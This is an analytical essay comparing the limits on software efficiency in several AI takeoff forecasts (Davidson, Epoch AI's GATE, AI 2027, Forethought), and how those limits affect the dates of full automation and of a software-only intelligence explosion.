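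*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post whose author disclaims any expertise in the subject, argues that current methods have little room for improvement. It suggests that, apart from the transformer, changes to the learning algorithm since 2018 have improved efficiency less than tenfold. Much of the other work adapts software to particular chips, where the possible gain is limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

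The post checks this against nanochat, a program by Andrej Karpathy that trains a model matching GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. The post attributes sixfold of this 600-fold saving over seven years to cheaper hardware, which leaves a hundredfold for software, or about 1.9-fold a year. This agrees closely with the small experiments, but GPT-2 is also a small model by current standards, and matching it is a form of catch-up. None of this evidence covers the reinforcement learning behind much of the progress since 2024.

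### What the measured rates imply for GATE

The table shows how much of GATE's headroom each rate would use between January 2025 and December 2026, and when software would pass GATE's limit if the rate continued. Epoch AI used the threefold rate, a 2024 estimate for language models, for GATE.

| Yearly improvement | Source | Type of estimate | OOMs gained by December 2026 | Year software passes 10^4 |
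|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Dwarkesh Podcast | Small experiments | 0.4 | 2045 |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 0.6 | 2037 |
| 3-fold | 2024 estimate | Statistical, main training only | 0.9 | 2033 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | Frontier | 1.5 | 2030 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | Personal best guess | 1.9 | 2029 |
| 16-fold | MIRI (median) | Catch-up | 2.3 | 2028 |
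| 60-fold | MIRI (weighted average) | Catch-up | 3.4 | 2027 |

None of the rates in the table uses up all 4 OOMs by the end of 2026, so they are all compatible with GATE's default limit. A limit of 50, the lowest in the GATE paper's range, would already be too low at a rate of tenfold a year. In GATE's simulation, software efficiency initially grows 70% a year, and growth slows unless research spending rises enough. With constant spending, efficiency gains at most about 0.4 OOMs over the same period, which is close to the result of the smallest experiments but far below the frontier estimates.

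Faster progress is not in itself a reason to believe there is more room for improvement, because software that improves tenfold a year could have 4 OOMs left while software that improves twofold a year has 12. But if the frontier estimates are roughly right, progress must slow sharply within the next few years to stay within GATE's limit, and there is no direct evidence that it is about to slow.

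### Observations that would count against each limit

The clearest evidence against a limit of 10^4 would be a developer matching the best models of January 2025 with less than a ten-thousandth of their training computation, without learning from a stronger model. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, that would happen in 2030. GATE's taper can be tested earlier, because the taper should halve growth by the time software is 100 times as efficient as in 2025, on top of ordinary diminishing returns. If the same research effort still improved efficiency almost as fast at that point, a limit of 10^4 with this taper would be very doubtful.

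AI that could do every task after a training run of less than 10^32.5 FLOP would also be incompatible with GATE's default settings. Such a result would not show which setting was wrong, since either a training requirement well below 10^36.5 or a higher software limit would explain it equally well.

The most informative evidence about Davidson's limit of 10^12 would be the amount of computation needed to train the first AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Suppose a company trained one with 10^28 FLOP after software had become 10,000 times more efficient since 2020. With 2020 algorithms, the training would have taken 10^32 FLOP, and the brain comparison would support a limit of only 10^8. But if an AI matched an adult expert after far less than 10^24 FLOP of training, without help from a larger model, that would show that software can be more efficient than the brain and that 10^12 may be too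 low.

Forethought's range is harder to test before AI automates AI research. If software progress stalled after 2 or 3 OOMs once that had happened, despite a huge research effort, the lower bound of 6 would look too high, though a shortage of computation for experiments could also cause this. Researchers could test part of the estimate now by training networks with far less data per parameter than the Chinchilla law recommends and measuring whether the penalty grows as fast as the 4.5-OOM calculation assumes.

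*AI 2027* and its successor give no limit on software efficiency that a measurement could exceed. Evidence would count against them only if software efficiency stopped rising altogether while research continued to grow.

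## Whether the limits affect the path to full automation

Davidson's trillionfold limit has little effect on his simulation before full automation. GATE's ten-thousandfold limit probably delays it by half a year to four and a half years. These are rough calculations from published inputs and growth rates, not outputs of the models.

GATE defines full automation as AI being able to do every task, physical as well as cognitive, even if humans still do some of the work. Davidson's definition covers only cognitive tasks.

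### Software's contribution in Davidson's simulation

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) projects full automation in 2044 under its best-guess inputs, about five years after AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. Full automation requires the largest training run to reach 10^36 effective FLOP, so S at that point equals 10^36 divided by that run's physical FLOP.

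The PaLM training run had used 3 × 10^24 FLOP by 2022. Unless the largest training runs shrink, software can be at most about 3 × 10^11 times as efficient as in 2020 when a developer first trains AGI, so a hard cap of 10^12 would never take effect before then. This is because the limit probably comes from the brain comparison, and software could reach it before AGI only if training AGI took no more computation than a brain performs in 30 years.

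The cap wouldn't hold back the running of AI either. Davidson finds that a shortage of computation for running AI rarely delays automation. He estimates that by the time a developer trains AGI, there would be enough computation to run about 10 trillion copies of it.

Software efficiency stays well below the cap, because much of the progress comes from better chips and bigger budgets. Davidson published the median doubling time of software efficiency across 10,000 simulations at four dates before full automation. The table converts these doubling times into OOMs, assuming that the growth rate changes smoothly between the dates and stays at the last published rate during the final year.

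| Period | Median doubling time of software efficiency | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to ten years before full automation | 2.9 years | 1.4 OOMs |
| Ten to five years before | 2.9 falling to 2.4 years | 0.6 OOMs |
| Five to two years before | 2.4 falling to 1.2 years | 0.5 OOMs |
| Two years to one year before | 1.2 falling to 0.2 years | 0.7 OOMs |
| Final year | 0.2 years | 1.5 OOMs |
| Total | | 4.7 OOMs |

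The final year is the most uncertain, since Davidson describes the software line in his charts as going "almost vertical" near AGI. If growth kept accelerating as quickly as in the year before, software would gain 4.2 OOMs in the final year and 7.4 in total. The same calculation for FLOP per dollar gives 4.9 OOMs since 2022. These totals add up to 12.3 OOMs, which exceeds the 11.5 between PaLM and the training requirement even if spending never grows, so they can't both be right for the best-guess run.

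With steady growth in the final year, software supplies 4.7 OOMs and FLOP per dollar 3.7, which leaves about 3 for spending. Even then, the software figure may be too high, because Davidson thinks that devoting a larger share of the world's AI chips to one training run could add 3 to 4 OOMs by itself, and he also expects total spending on chips to double every three years. The medians come from different simulations and needn't add up to the total for any single run, but 4 to 5 OOMs is a reasonable estimate of software's contribution, which leaves 7 or 8 of the original 12 OOMs unused.

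The result also holds for other training requirements. With a requirement of 10^39 FLOP and the limit still at 10^12, a hard cap could delay AGI only if the largest training run used less than 10^27 physical FLOP. In the best-guess simulation, the largest training run reaches about 2 × 10^31 FLOP by 2044. Davidson's scenario with the higher requirement reaches full automation in 2050, when the largest training run should be at least that big.

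### If Davidson's limit works gradually

With 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of headroom and the taper that GATE uses, research that would otherwise have raised software efficiency by 4.7 OOMs raises it by 3.9. The result is the same if r, the returns to software research, falls in proportion to the remaining headroom, because Davidson calculates software growth by multiplying r by the growth in cumulative research.

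At the end of the simulation, software and hardware together would still be adding about 2 OOMs a year, so making up the missing 0.8 OOMs would take about five months. The actual delay would probably be longer, because slightly less capable AI would also have contributed less to research throughout the preceding years.

Even a year is fairly short for a simulation that runs until 2044, and it is within the variation between published results. Davidson reports medians of 2.9 years for takeoff and 2043 for full automation, whereas the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 3.6 years and 2045. On this evidence, the default limit hardly binds before full automation.

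GATE's much lower limit would have a clearer effect in Davidson's model. With a limit of 10^4 relative to 2020, the taper would reduce software's contribution from 4.7 to 2.8 OOMs and delay full automation by about 16 months, again ignoring the effect on AI's research contribution. With a hard cap at the same level instead of a taper, software would stop improving about six months before the original date of full automation, and the delay would be about eight months.

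### What the sensitivity analysis shows

Davidson names only the seven inputs that most affect takeoff speed, and doesn't say whether his sensitivity analysis varied the software limit. If it did, the limit had less effect than the seventh input on the list, which is how much AI can compensate for a smaller training run by thinking longer.

Davidson finds that including that trade-off brings full automation forward by about five years in the best-guess scenario. The trade-off also makes the software limit less important, because each OOM that AI gains by thinking longer is one fewer needed from training.

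The software limit isn't on the list, which is consistent with the calculation above but doesn't strongly support it. Epoch AI calls the exercise a "superficial sensitivity analysis", and changing one input at a time can miss combinations in which the limit matters, such as a low limit together with slow progress in chips.

### GATE's compute budget

GATE starts in 2025 with a largest training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra. The training requirement is 10^36.5 effective FLOP, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude higher.

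Extra inference, the computation that AI uses while doing a task, can close part of this gap. Epoch AI assumes that up to 5 OOMs of extra inference are useful, and that every 2 OOMs improve performance as much as 1 OOM of training. Inference can therefore supply 2.5 OOMs, leaving 8.3 for other sources.

Software can supply at most 4 of these OOMs because of the limit. Hardware efficiency can supply at most 5, since Epoch AI starts it at 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar spent on chips and limits it to 10^23. The rest has to come from buying more chips or moving computation from other uses to training. At the start of 2025, GATE has 10^28 FLOP per year available for running AI, 200 times as much as the largest training run uses. Moving all of it to training would add 2.3 OOMs.

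The next table shows how much must come from hardware efficiency and from additional or reallocated computation under different software limits. The taper keeps software from quite reaching its limit, so the last column shows how much must come from those other sources if software covers half its headroom.

| Software limit | Most that software can supply | Needed from other sources if software reaches the limit | Needed if software covers half its headroom |
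|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7 OOMs | 6.6 OOMs | 7.5 OOMs |
| 10^4 | 4 OOMs | 4.3 OOMs | 6.3 OOMs |
| 10^8 | 8 OOMs | 0.3 OOMs | 4.3 OOMs |
| 10^12 | 12 OOMs | None | 2.3 OOMs |

With the default limit of 10^4, several combinations are enough. If software and hardware each covered half their headroom, software would supply 2 OOMs and hardware 2.5. The remaining 3.8 could come from moving nearly all computation to training and having about 30 times as many chips. If hardware reached its limit and software still covered half its headroom, 1.3 OOMs of additional or reallocated computation would be enough. With a limit of 10^12, if software covered half its headroom, reallocation alone could supply the rest.

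At the default training requirement, no software limit makes full automation impossible. Even if software never improved, hardware efficiency could supply 5 orders of magnitude, reallocation could supply 2.3, and ten times as many chips would supply the remaining one. A low limit could still delay full automation for a very long time. If the requirement is 10^41, the top of Epoch AI's range, and software can improve at most 50-fold, the world would need more than 6,000 times as many chips, even with hardware efficiency and reallocation at their maximums.

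If developers took computation from research experiments to enlarge the training run, software would probably improve more slowly, and the budget leaves out this effect. In *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt points out that GATE doesn't discuss how much computation goes to these experiments, which he thinks use more than either training or useful inference.

Extra inference also takes a lot of computation. Epoch AI assumes that AI needs at least 10^24 effective FLOP a year to match one worker on the hardest tasks. If the training run is 2.5 OOMs too small for such a task, the requirement rises by 5 OOMs, to 10^29 effective FLOP a year. That is ten times all the computation available for running AI at the start of 2025. So when AI first becomes able to do every task in GATE, there may be enough computation to run only a few AI workers on the hardest ones. A lower software limit reduces that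 number further, because S multiplies the computation for running AI too.

### Ten years with GATE's taper

The budget shows which combinations are sufficient, but it doesn't measure how much software progress slows as it approaches the limit. To isolate this effect, suppose software efficiency initially grows at a rate of 0.7 a year, with no diminishing returns and no increase in research spending. After ten years, software is about 1,100 times as efficient with no limit, 485 times with a limit of 10^12 and 135 times with GATE's limit of 10^4.

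The two limits are 8 OOMs apart, but the resulting software gains differ by only a factor of 3.6. Both simulations start with the same growth rate and taper it according to the share of the headroom that software has used. Without a limit, software would gain 3 OOMs over the decade, which is three-quarters of the headroom under the lower limit and one-quarter under the higher one. On average, the taper leaves 70% of that growth under the lower limit and 88% under the higher one, so software gains 2.1 and 2.7 OOMs respectively. Removing the limit would add only another factor of 2.3.

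The difference grows quickly over longer periods. After 20 years, software is about 1,300 times as efficient with the lower limit and 59,000 times as efficient with the higher one, a factor of 44. The software limit therefore matters much more if other constraints delay full automation into the 2040s.

The starting growth rate is ambiguous. Epoch AI describes 70% a year as roughly a doubling every 16 months, but the equation uses 0.7 as a continuous growth rate, which doubles software efficiency every 12 months. At the slower pace, the ten-year results are about 180 with no limit, 114 with a limit of 10^12 and 53 with a limit of 10^4. The results under the two limits then differ by a factor of only 2.2.

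Diminishing returns reduce the effect of the limit further, because they keep software efficiency further below it. The table gives software efficiency after ten years, from an initial growth rate of 0.7. It includes both values that Epoch AI's publications imply for φ, the exponent for diminishing returns.

| Assumption | Limit of 10^4 | Limit of 10^12 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diminishing returns | 135 | 485 | 1,100 |
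| φ = 0.11, constant research spending | 59 | 119 | 176 |
| φ = 0.32, constant research spending | 24 | 33 | 39 |

In an actual GATE simulation, the planner can increase research spending, so software would improve faster than in the last two rows. It would probably still not reach the values in the first row, because software growth responds weakly to extra spending. With φ at 0.32, diminishing returns slow software progress far more than the limit does.

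### How long GATE's limit delays full automation

Estimating a delay requires an assumption about physical computation. If half the world's AI computation goes to training from the start, the largest training run is 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) bigger. The remaining 6.3 OOMs must come from software and from growth in physical computation, including better chips.

Under Epoch AI's default inputs, investment in AI computation starts at $200 billion a year. GATE makes rapid expansion very expensive, so only about $13 billion's worth of this turns into additional capacity, but that is enough to expand physical computation by about 0.4 OOMs a year after allowing for chips that fail. This seems a plausible starting pace, but sustaining it would require investment to roughly double every year and exceed 2025 gross world product within ten years. At 0.2 OOMs a year, investment would still be below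 $3 trillion a year after 17 years.

The table shows how many years after the start of 2025 AI could do every task. It ignores diminishing returns to software research.

| Software limit | Physical computation grows 0.4 OOMs a year | Physical computation grows 0.2 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.0 | 23.1 |
| 10^4 | 10.3 | 17.0 |
| 10^8 | 9.6 | 14.5 |
| 10^12 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| No limit | 9.0 | 12.5 |

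Compared with no limit, GATE's default limit delays full automation by about 16 months if physical computation grows quickly and by four and a half years if it grows slowly. Raising the limit from 10^4 to 10^12 removes most of that delay, about 11 months in the first case and just over three years in the second. Raising it from 10^8 to 10^12 makes much less difference, so a modeller interested only in the date of full automation doesn't need to know whether software efficiency can improve by 8 or 12 orders of magnitude.

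If φ is 0.32 and research spending is constant, full automation comes later under every limit, but the limit accounts for less of the wait. The default limit then delays full automation by about half a year if physical growth is fast and by 1.7 years if it is slow.

Most of the delay probably falls within takeoff. By default, Epoch AI assumes that AI can do 20% of tasks once effective training compute, adjusted for extra inference, reaches about 10^30.6 FLOP, so going from 20% to 100% takes another 5.9 orders of magnitude. Inference and early reallocation would supply nearly everything AI needs to reach 20%, so software would still be close to its 2025 efficiency at that point. The taper would slow software progress mainly after that.

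These calculations leave out the economic part of GATE. Slower automation would reduce output and therefore the money available for chips and research, which would lengthen the delay. But a planner who expects software to stall might invest more in hardware. Only running the model with and without the limit can show which effect is larger.

Epoch AI says it plans to publish a sensitivity analysis for GATE. In its experience so far, the most important inputs are the training requirement, how far below that requirement AI starts automating tasks, and the returns to hardware and software research. The software limit is not on this list, but it could still delay full automation by a year or two, a small effect next to that of changing the training requirement from 10^33 to 10^41, which adds 8 OOMs to the budget.

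Greenblatt found GATE's website hard to use for comparisons because simulations were slow and one combination of inputs never finished. He also found that even the website's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation for takeoff, and he wasn't sure which inputs caused the difference. A higher software limit alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because removing the limit entirely saves at most a few years in the calculations above.

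### AI 2027 and human-only years

The April 2025 takeoff forecast for *AI 2027* has no software limit that a modeller could remove. Any beliefs Kokotajlo and Lifland had about the remaining room for improvement are already part of their estimates of human-only years. The useful test is whether software can improve enough to allow the progress they describe.

The closest milestone to full automation is the superhuman AI researcher, which can do all AI research but not necessarily every other job. In the median case, humans working without AI would need 4 years to get there from the superhuman coder, which the forecast assumes will arrive in March 2027. Adding the 2.2 years from the start of 2025 to March 2027 gives about 6.2 years of progress at the human pace, ignoring any help from AI before the superhuman coder. The next table converts this into OOMs at several rates of software improvement.

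| Software improvement in a human-only year | Gain from 2025 to the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (GATE's initial rate) | 1.4 OOMs |
| 3-fold | 3.0 OOMs |
| 6-fold | 4.8 OOMs |
| 10-fold | 6.2 OOMs |

At threefold yearly progress, the forecast would fit within GATE's limit of 10^4, though a taper would already have slowed software progress a great deal. At sixfold yearly progress, software would reach the limit before AI could do all of AI research. Davidson's limit leaves room for at least 10 orders of magnitude of improvement after 2025, which is enough in every row. The conversion is rough because rates of progress were measured while computation and research staff were also growing, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland hold the computation for training and experiments fixed after March 2027.

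A plateau in the progress multiplier has an effect before this milestone only if it is below 25, the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier. If the multiplier stayed at the superhuman coder's 5, the median time for the step would be about ten months instead of five.

In the AI Futures Model, the limit on research taste usually has little effect on the time to superintelligence. It should have even less effect on the earlier date when AI can do all AI research, because any delay before that date would also delay superintelligence.

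## Whether the limits affect what happens after full automation

Before full automation, better chips and bigger budgets can make up for slow progress in software. If AI then does all the research while the stock of hardware stays fixed, progress can come only from software, so the limit on software efficiency also limits effective compute. Each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who can then improve software further. If r, the returns to software research, is above 1, progress accelerates until returns fall or software reaches a hard cap.

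Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI built their main simulation to forecast the period after full automation. Davidson's Open Philanthropy report focuses on the transition to AGI because he thinks a fast takeoff is most likely to begin then. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that Epoch AI doesn't claim GATE makes good predictions close to or after full automation.

In Davidson's model, the share of tasks that AI can do cannot rise above 100%, so the model may count an AI much more intelligent than people only as a larger number of ordinary AIs. A commenter raised this possibility with snewman, a software engineer who blogs about AI, and suspected that it makes progress after AGI look too slow. snewman wasn't sure how the model handles such an AI, but agreed that this method could underestimate progress, because one extremely intelligent AI might be worth a very large number of less intelligent ones.

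### Davidson's estimate of 2 to 3 OOMs

In a separate analysis of the period after full automation, Davidson calls accelerating progress on fixed hardware a "software-only singularity". Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise his view as a 65% chance that this happens, with a median gain of 2 to 3 OOMs if it does. Davidson's own sentence, which snewman quotes in a comment on *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, gives the same numbers and makes clear that he expects the singularity to end after 2 to 3 OOMs. Software can keep improving afterwards, but each doubling takes longer than the one before, which Davidson calls a "software fizzle".

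In Davidson's main simulation, software efficiency rises by roughly 4.7 OOMs between 2020 and full automation. Another 2 to 3 OOMs would bring the total to about 7 or 8, so the acceleration would end 4 or 5 OOMs below a hard cap at 10^12, and the cap would play no part in ending it.

A distant limit that gradually erodes returns could still account for roughly the gain Davidson expects, which is 2 to 3 OOMs. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that his best guess for r at full automation was 2 in 2022. If r started at 2 and fell in proportion to the remaining 7.3 OOMs of headroom, it would reach 1 after about 3.7 OOMs. If it started at 1.25, the value in his main simulation, it would reach 1 after about 1.5 OOMs. His estimate lies between these results. He expects returns to get worse before software efficiency becomes infinite, but this could happen for reasons other than a limit.

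The limit affects how efficient software eventually becomes more than it affects when AI becomes superintelligent. Davidson's best guess is that AI would go from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year, mainly because software efficiency would already be doubling about once a year and AGI would increase research effort more than tenfold. At ten times that pace, software efficiency would rise by 3 orders of magnitude in a year.

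The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a much faster case in a footnote, in which AI suddenly becomes able to do all software research and a shortage of computation doesn't hold it back. Davidson assumes that about 20,000 skilled people currently double software efficiency in two years, and that developers might be able to run 10 million AGIs of equal skill. He calculates that the next doubling would be 1,000 times faster and take less than a day, but he divides by 10,000 people instead of 20,000. The correct ratio is 500, which gives about a day and a half. Even with no further acceleration, software efficiency would then rise by 3 OOMs in about two weeks. Davidson gives such a large jump only about a 6% probability.

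snewman expects progress after AGI to be somewhat slower than Davidson does. Text written by people becomes less useful for training once AI surpasses them, and human intelligence no longer proves that the next level of ability is achievable. Both problems would appear at about the time of full automation, even if the ultimate limit on software were many OOMs away.

### Why software progress doesn't run away in GATE

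In GATE, better software speeds up research only by raising economic output, part of which the planner spends on research. Kokotajlo and Lifland connect this design to Epoch AI's view that most of AI's value will come from automating the wider economy.

Each stage weakens the feedback. Suppose software becomes ten times as efficient, this doubles economic output, and the planner keeps spending the same share of output on research. The research budget then doubles, but with a spending exponent of 0.14, this raises software growth by only 10%. Diminishing returns cut growth to 48% of its earlier rate if φ is 0.32, or to 78% if φ is 0.11. Growth therefore slows even with no software limit.

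The feedback is strongest if output and research spending rise in full proportion to software efficiency. Even then, growth would fall by about a third with each OOM if φ were 0.32. If φ were 0.11, growth would rise by about 7% per OOM without a limit, but GATE's taper would cancel this increase unless the headroom were more than about 15 OOMs. Raising the limit from 10^4 to 10^12 would therefore not make growth accelerate with either value of φ.

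Users of Epoch AI's GATE model can change the returns to research and relax the software limit, but neither change makes AI researchers an input to software research. After full automation, the economy in GATE can keep adding chips and running more AI on them. The software limit reduces how much work each chip does, which can matter a great deal over decades, but it isn't what prevents a sudden burst of software progress.

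### The argument for a gain of less than tenfold

Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Erdil and Barnett expect such a burst to be small in reality too. Erdil and Barnett think the need for computation and data will soon bring r below 1, if it isn't already, so software efficiency would improve less than tenfold. Davidson and Houlden also describe them as sceptical that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

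Davidson and Houlden's own growth equations illustrate the argument about experiments. Research input is labour^α × computation^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1. Doubling both the number of researchers and the computation for experiments doubles research input, but doubling only the number of researchers raises it by a factor of 2^α. For example, if r is 1.4 when both grow and α is 0.5, r falls to 0.7 on fixed hardware. Past estimates of r come from years in which researchers had more and more computation, so they could easily be too high for a period when hardware is fixed.

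Kokotajlo and Lifland expect r to stay well above 1, mainly because estimates based on efficiency leave out improvements that let AI do something new. Davidson doubles r to allow for such improvements, but they think this is not enough. Their median for r is 4, compared with 1.2 in Davidson's more recent work.

They also dispute that a task AI can't speed up must hold back the whole research process. In their example, running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't shorten it, but AI could still more than double the pace of progress by choosing better experiments. This is a good answer to the claim that slow tasks put a fixed limit on research speed, but it doesn't establish that r is above 1. Choosing experiments twice as well doubles the pace only once. For progress to keep accelerating, the choice of experiments has to keep improving as software does, by enough to outweigh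 the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that research and development explains only about 20% of growth in labour productivity, while most of the rest comes from giving each worker more capital. They add that automating AI research would require such broad abilities that AI might automate ordinary work first. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that research could still quickly produce huge capabilities, and that companies have the incentive and the data to automate it early. These arguments concern the economic value and timing of automated research, so they have little bearing on how far software could improve once research is automated.

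An r below 1 isn't enough to keep the gain under tenfold, because the gain also depends on how fast progress is at the start. Suppose software was improving sixfold a year before full automation, and automation makes progress eight times faster (Davidson and Houlden's median). With r constant at 0.7 and no loss from duplicated work, software would gain about 130-fold in the first year. To keep that year's gain below tenfold, r would have to be less than about 0.4. If automation brought no initial speed-up, an r of 0.7 would give only about a fourfold gain. Erdil and Barnett's conclusion therefore holds only if the initial speed-up is small or r is very low. A severe shortage of computation for experiments could cause both.

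If they are right, the burst would end before reaching even GATE's limit, provided that software had used less than 3 of its 4 OOMs when AI took over the research. A developer could then speed up progress again by buying more computation for experiments.

### The gain implied by *AI 2027*

The April 2025 takeoff forecast doesn't state a gain in software efficiency, but its figures for research effort imply a gain in the value of AI's research work. Cumulative research effort rises from 10 to 15 years, or about 0.6 doublings, between AI that can replace the company's median researcher and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Kokotajlo and Lifland pair this step with a fivefold increase in the progress multiplier, or 2.3 doublings. They get an r of about 4 by dividing 2.3 by 0.6.

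The median step from the SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) takes 19 more years of human research, and the step from there to artificial superintelligence (ASI) takes another 95, which brings the total to 129. Growing from 10 to 129 years is 3.7 doublings. With r at 4, the value of AI's research work would double almost 15 times, a gain of about 4.4 OOMs.

Adding medians in this way is only approximate, because the distributions are skewed and the length of each step depends on the one before. Entering the median inputs into the forecast's formulas gives 114 years instead of 129. That implies a gain of 4.2 OOMs, so the error is small when measured in OOMs.

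The gain doesn't depend on r, because Kokotajlo and Lifland define the milestones by the gaps in ability between them. The SAR is one gap above the median researcher, the SIAR is two gaps above the SAR, and ASI is about three above the SIAR. If each gap is worth a factor of 5, the six gaps multiply to about 16,000. A lower r would mean that AI needs more research to reach ASI, but the gain would be the same. The forecast assumes that software has enough room to improve for all six gaps. If it didn't, superintelligence would be impossible on the fixed hardware, no matter how long AI did research.

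The forecast's own progress multipliers imply a smaller gain. They rise from about 5 for the automated median researcher to 2,000 for ASI, a 400-fold increase (2.6 orders of magnitude). The gain is smaller partly because the multipliers above the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) reflect only better research taste.

These figures measure the value of an AI's contribution to research, whereas S measures how much computation a developer saves in training. Making that contribution ten times as valuable might take much more or much less than a tenfold improvement in software. The AI Futures Model, the successor to this forecast, gives one way to convert between the two. In Lifland's median case, each doubling of effective compute brings 0.248 doublings of research taste. The progress multiplier rises 80-fold from the SAR to ASI. If that increase came entirely from research taste, it would require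 7.7 OOMs of software progress on fixed hardware, nearly twice GATE's total headroom.

This is probably more than Kokotajlo and Lifland had in mind in April 2025, because they later lowered their estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. With Davidson's value of 1.25 for r, the gain would be far smaller. Cumulative effort grows from 15 to 129 years between the SAR and ASI, or 3.1 doublings, which would raise software efficiency by only 1.2 OOMs. GATE's limit would therefore either leave plenty of room for the forecast or rule out its last steps, depending on the conversion. Davidson's limit would leave ample room for a gain of 1.2 OOMs but might not quite allow 7.7, because only 7 or 8 OOMs would remain if software had already gained 4 or 5 since 2020.

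### A limit that affects every simulation

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulation for Forethought covers the period after full automation of AI research, rather than of the whole economy. It begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The computation for experiments stays constant, and the amount of AI research grows in proportion to software efficiency.

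Each time software efficiency doubles, r falls by the same amount, and it reaches 0 at the limit. Suppose r starts at 1.2, the median estimate, and software has 10 doublings of headroom (about 3 orders of magnitude). After one doubling r is 1.08, and after two it is 0.96, so progress no longer accelerates. With 50 doublings of headroom, r stays above 1 for more than eight doublings. So the limit changes the path from the first doubling in every run, as GATE's taper does.

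Davidson and Houlden draw values from three ranges: 0.4 to 3.6 for r, 2-fold to 32-fold for the initial speed-up, and 6 to 16 OOMs for the headroom. They measure the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, when effective compute grew by about 1 OOM (tenfold) a year.

| AI progress from software alone | Probability within one year | Probability within four months |
|---|---|---|
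| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Davidson and Houlden quote Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a gain of six orders of magnitude might let a company run 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Their own rough calculation gives about a 20% chance that progress would be faster than in the median *AI 2027* forecast.

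The larger outcomes depend on headroom. Ten years of progress in one year requires more than 10 OOMs of headroom and an r that stays high until software is close to the limit. Thirty years of progress in one year would require 30 OOMs, or a new approach to AI whose advantages aren't measured as effective compute.

GATE's software limit alone would reduce the probability of even the three-year outcome from about 60% to almost zero. If software improved sixfold a year from the start of 2025, it would have about 2.5 orders of magnitude of improvement left by the end of 2026, already less than the 3 this outcome needs. Before full automation, however, the same limit delays GATE's simulated path by a few years at most.

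Davidson and Houlden say their rule for lowering r could be too aggressive or too conservative. A rule that kept r constant until software was close to the limit would allow much longer acceleration. They also assume that additional AI research can always partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can't, progress could level off long before the limit affects returns. They hold computation constant, but they expect it would probably still be growing, which would add to the progress from software.

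### Falling returns or the limit itself

Davidson treats the value of r as the "crucial empirical question" for whether software progress speeds up or slows down. The value of r also largely determines whether the software limit matters. The next table applies Davidson and Houlden's rule for lowering r to two starting values. As before, it assumes that software was improving sixfold a year, that full automation makes this eight times faster, and that no progress is lost to duplicated work. The results are illustrative and do not come from running their model.

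| Headroom at full automation | Gain before acceleration ends, r starts at 1.2 | Gain in the first year, r starts at 1.2 | Gain in the first year, r starts at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 OOMs | 0.7 OOMs | 3.1 OOMs | 1.7 OOMs |
| 6 OOMs | 1.0 OOMs | 3.9 OOMs | 1.8 OOMs |
| 11 OOMs | 1.8 OOMs | 5.5 OOMs | 1.9 OOMs |
| 16 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs | 6.9 OOMs | 2.0 OOMs |
| No limit | Acceleration never ends | Infinite after about five months | 2.1 OOMs |

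If r starts at 0.7, removing a limit 4 OOMs away adds only 0.4 OOMs to the first year's gain. Progress slows down even without the limit, and a modeller could leave it out with little effect on the result. If r starts at 1.2, a limit is necessary for a finite result, and moving it from 4 to 16 OOMs away more than doubles the number of OOMs gained in the first year.

In every row with a limit, acceleration ends when software has used only a sixth of its headroom. Under this rule, the limit makes returns fall while software is still many OOMs below its maximum, so someone watching the takeoff might wrongly conclude that the limit was irrelevant. Davidson's estimate of 2 to 3 OOMs fits this explanation, but it also fits research running short of experiments or data, as Erdil and Barnett expect.

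More hardware would help to tell these explanations apart. If a shortage of experiments had lowered the returns, giving AI researchers ten times as much computation should make software efficiency grow noticeably faster again. If software were running out of improvements, the same hardware would allow bigger training runs and more AI to run, but would do little to speed up gains in efficiency.
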